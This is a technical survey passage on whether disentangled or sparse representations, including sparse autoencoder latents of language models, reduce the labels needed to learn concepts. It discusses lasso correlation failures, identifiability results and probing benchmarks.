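Correlation between dimensions becomes more harmful as $s$ grows, because an irrelevant dimension can correlate with several relevant ones at once. Suppose a concept is the sum of four uncorrelated dimensions, and a fifth, irrelevant dimension has a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. The concept's correlation is 0.5 with each relevant dimension but 0.6 with the irrelevant one, so ranking the dimensions by Pearson correlation would put the irrelevant one first.

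The lasso handles this case better. At a threshold of 0.1 and without noise, it gives each relevant dimension a weight of 0.89 and the irrelevant one 0.03. But no penalty setting removes the irrelevant dimension while keeping all four relevant ones. For dimensions of equal variance, this kind of failure can start at a correlation of 0.25 when four are relevant, but would require a correlation of 1 if only one were.

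Some composite concepts are not sums of separate effects from each dimension. The "match" variable from the earlier example is yes for a red object on the left or a blue one on the right, so it depends on colour and side only in combination. If all four combinations are equally common, neither colour nor side alone is related to the label. The group lasso then returns a row of zeros, as it would for a concept that the encoder has missed entirely. Adding a group of product features for each pair of dimensions would solve this. With 32 dimensions, the 496 pairs add little to the difficulty of the search, but each pair needs 16 coefficients if each dimension has four features.

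### Why sparsity needs the right axes

A sparsity penalty helps a predictor only if the concept depends on only a few of the learned dimensions. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) analyses this for representations that equal the true factors multiplied by an invertible matrix $L$. Without a penalty, $L$ doesn't change the fitted model's predictions, because the weights $WL^{-1}$ fit the learned dimensions as well as the weights $W$ fit the true factors.

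The form of $L$ matters when the number of non-zero weights is limited. If $L$ only reorders and rescales the factors, $WL^{-1}$ has as many non-zero columns as $W$, so the limit reduces overfitting without excluding the correct weights. If $L$ is a rotation, $WL^{-1}$ is usually dense, and the limit then excludes them.

Rotating the factors can greatly reduce how much of a concept a few dimensions explain. Suppose five of 100 independent factors with unit variance determine the concept. On the true factors, five weights explain all of the concept's variance. After a random rotation, the concept depends slightly on all 100 dimensions, and the best five explain only a little over a quarter of its variance.

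Lachapelle and colleagues compared the lasso with ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, on frozen disentangled and rotated representations. The lasso on the disentangled representation generalised best when 5% of the factors were relevant and the sample was very small. With more samples, all four combinations performed similarly. This may explain why Locatello and colleagues could not confirm that disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed for prediction, because the benefit depends on having a sparse task, a sparse predictor and few labels together.

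*Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) states the same contrast in terms of sample size. For a label that depends on $s$ of $k$ factors, it gives an upper bound of order $s\log k$ when the representation has the factors on separate axes, and a lower bound of order $k$ when the representation is randomly rotated. With three relevant factors out of 1,000, these bounds are about 21 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

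It is less clear whether the smaller number applies to their own encoder. The encoder compresses heart and brain recordings into a fixed set of vectors and penalises redundancy between them. The penalty depends on the determinant of a matrix of inner products, which stays the same when the vectors are rotated into each other. It can therefore keep the encoder from storing the same information twice, but it does not favour the right axes over rotated ones.

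### Tasks that force the axes into place

Sparse prediction can also help train the encoder. Suppose some tasks depend only on hue and others only on position, and each task may use just one learned dimension. A rotated encoder needs two dimensions for every task, so only an encoder with hue and position on separate axes can solve them all within the limit. Lachapelle and colleagues prove more generally that, among encoders that let every task-specific predictor be as sparse as the true one, those that fit the data best are disentangled up to order and scale.

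The theorem allows dependent factors and does not require them to determine the whole image, but it does require an infinite and varied supply of tasks. If every task used both hue and position, rotating the two would not break any limit. The weight combinations also cannot come from a finite list, because an encoder could adapt its axes to those combinations. Lachapelle and colleagues confirmed that a tractable version of the method can separate the factors of *3D Shapes*, a set of rendered images, using tasks built from those factors.

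When the encoder has more dimensions than there are factors, limiting the number of dimensions per task does not prevent duplicates. The encoder could store hue twice, with half of the tasks using each copy. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) adds a second penalty to discourage this. The method adds up the absolute weights that all tasks give to each dimension, divides by the total and penalises the entropy of the result. If the tasks use two dimensions equally, the entropy is 0.69. If they spread the same weight equally over four, it is 1.39, so duplicates increase the penalty.

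The identifiability result of Fumero and colleagues covers an unknown number of factors, but it assumes that the factors are independent. It also requires that, for every factor, there is some chance that two randomly drawn tasks share only that factor or that only one of them depends on it. The experiments used yes-or-no tasks such as "there is a big object on the left", which depends on size and horizontal position. Across several sets of synthetic images, the same network without the penalties was about as accurate on the tasks but had much lower disentanglement, so accuracy alone can't be used to detect wrong axes. For real photographs, Fumero and colleagues concede that they cannot measure disentanglement and that a single set of true factors may not exist.

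Both methods still need labels, but for many tasks instead of for the factors, which helps when the task labels already exist. The task names can also help with interpretation. If "big object on the left" and "small object on the left" both use $M_2$, and tasks about size alone do not, then $M_2$ probably encodes horizontal position.

### Building concepts from factors

The methods described so far try to give each factor its own dimension. In *CoLiDR*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) argue that many human concepts will not match a single factor even when this succeeds. Their example is celebrity photographs labelled "black hair", "blonde hair", "wavy hair" and "straight hair". Hair colour and texture are plausible factors, and several labels share them. "Black hair" also combines blackness with the features that identify hair, and the same blackness can be part of a black beard. Sinha and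 colleagues object that GlanceNets, which ties each concept to one dimension, cannot represent such overlaps.

CoLiDR first trains an encoder and decoder with a penalty that favours independent dimensions. A small network then transforms each dimension separately, and each concept is a weighted sum of the results. This is close to the additive model above, except that the concepts share their curves. In the additive model, "red" and "green" can each have a different curve for hue. If CoLiDR's network for hue outputs a single number, both concepts must use the same curve and can differ only in its weight. Sharing curves saves parameters when there are many concepts, but it makes the model less flexible.

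Sinha and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of concept bottleneck models and GlanceNets on four data sets, and they show that correcting a concept can repair a wrong prediction. These results do not establish what the weights mean. Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that the independence penalty does not fix the axes, and the weighted sum does not limit a concept to a few dimensions. If "black hair" has weights on six dimensions, it may combine six factors, or the encoder may have mixed two factors across those dimensions. Because CoLiDR lets a concept draw on many dimensions, a poor encoder is harder to notice.

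### Features of language models

*Sparse autoencoders* apply a similar idea to language models. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds these activations from a much longer list of *latents*, only a few of which are non-zero for any one text. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept. Label savings depend on how many latents each concept involves, which can be many even when few are active for any one text.

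Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether using such latents reduces the number of labels needed. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and used the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, at the last token of each text. For each task they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the yes and no examples, then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. The comparison methods, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks, used the raw activations.

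To keep the comparison fair, the study used validation data to select the best method for each task, once with sparse-autoencoder regressions among the options and once without. It measured performance as the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With up to 1,024 training examples, a sparse-autoencoder regression was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower when these regressions were included.

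The test with few labels is more relevant here. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison at 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples, and found no meaningful average improvement at any of them. They got the same result with unbalanced classes. When they changed the language or wording of the test texts in eight tasks, ordinary logistic regression on the activations usually generalised better.

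These results contrast with Lachapelle and colleagues' simulation, where sparse regression helped most in very small samples. One possible reason is that each task depends on several latents, which would explain why regressions on more latents performed better. In one of the tasks with altered texts, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the classifier needed all eight latents they examined. Their method of selecting latents may also have contributed to the difference. They compared averages one latent at a time in raw units, which favours latents with large values and can favour an irrelevant latent that correlates with several relevant ones.

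Synthetic data can help separate poor features from composite concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from known features, so every concept is a single true feature, and tests how well a classifier detects when each feature is active. It scores classifiers by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of active cases found, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Logistic regressions on the activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. Composite concepts cannot explain this gap, so at least part of the problem is that the autoencoder does not recover the features cleanly. But the regressions learned from two million samples, so the benchmark does not show which method would do better with 20 labels.

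Two newer evaluations also compare different numbers of latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 1, 20 or 100 latents on four text-classification tasks and selects them separately in each cross-validation fold, so the held-out examples cannot influence the selection. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the best one or five latents on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. A large gain from using five latents instead of one would suggest that concepts are spread over several latents.

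*Beyond SAEs* also compares latents from training runs with different random seeds. If the latents were identifiable up to order and scale, every run would produce the same ones up to order and scale. The paper shows examples of latents that recur across runs, but a few matches do not establish that the whole dictionary recurs.

### Which assumptions carry over

Some of the matching guarantee's assumptions suit these latents well. The encoder stays fixed while the labelled sample is used. The guarantee also treats the feature values as given, so it doesn't matter that a latent is zero for most texts.

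The basic setting assumes one learned dimension per factor, which is much harder to defend for sparse autoencoders. They have far more latents than the activations have coordinates, and their shortfall on *SynthSAEBench* shows that they can miss features even in data designed to contain them. Yes-or-no labels also violate the assumption of Gaussian noise, as they do for images.

The correlation condition fails for a simpler reason, which is that there are so many latents. The smallest autoencoders Kantamneni and colleagues tested have about 16,000 latents, which form about 134 million pairs. Even if the latents were independent and roughly normal, the largest chance correlation between two of them across 1,024 texts would be about 0.18, well above the 0.07 limit. Getting every pair below the limit would take roughly 6,500 labelled texts.

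Keeping 16 latents leaves only 120 pairs, but selecting them by their relation to the label favours latents that are correlated with each other. Two latents that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label and are otherwise unrelated have a correlation of 0.25 with each other. Because the labels were also used to choose the latents, a guarantee that treats the features as fixed in advance would need a fresh set of labels for the regression.

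A rare latent may be zero on every labelled text. It then has no variance, so whitening is impossible and the regression has to leave it out. If a latent is active in one text out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 90% chance of containing no text where it is active. For a rare concept, this is another reason to label a balanced selection instead of a random sample.
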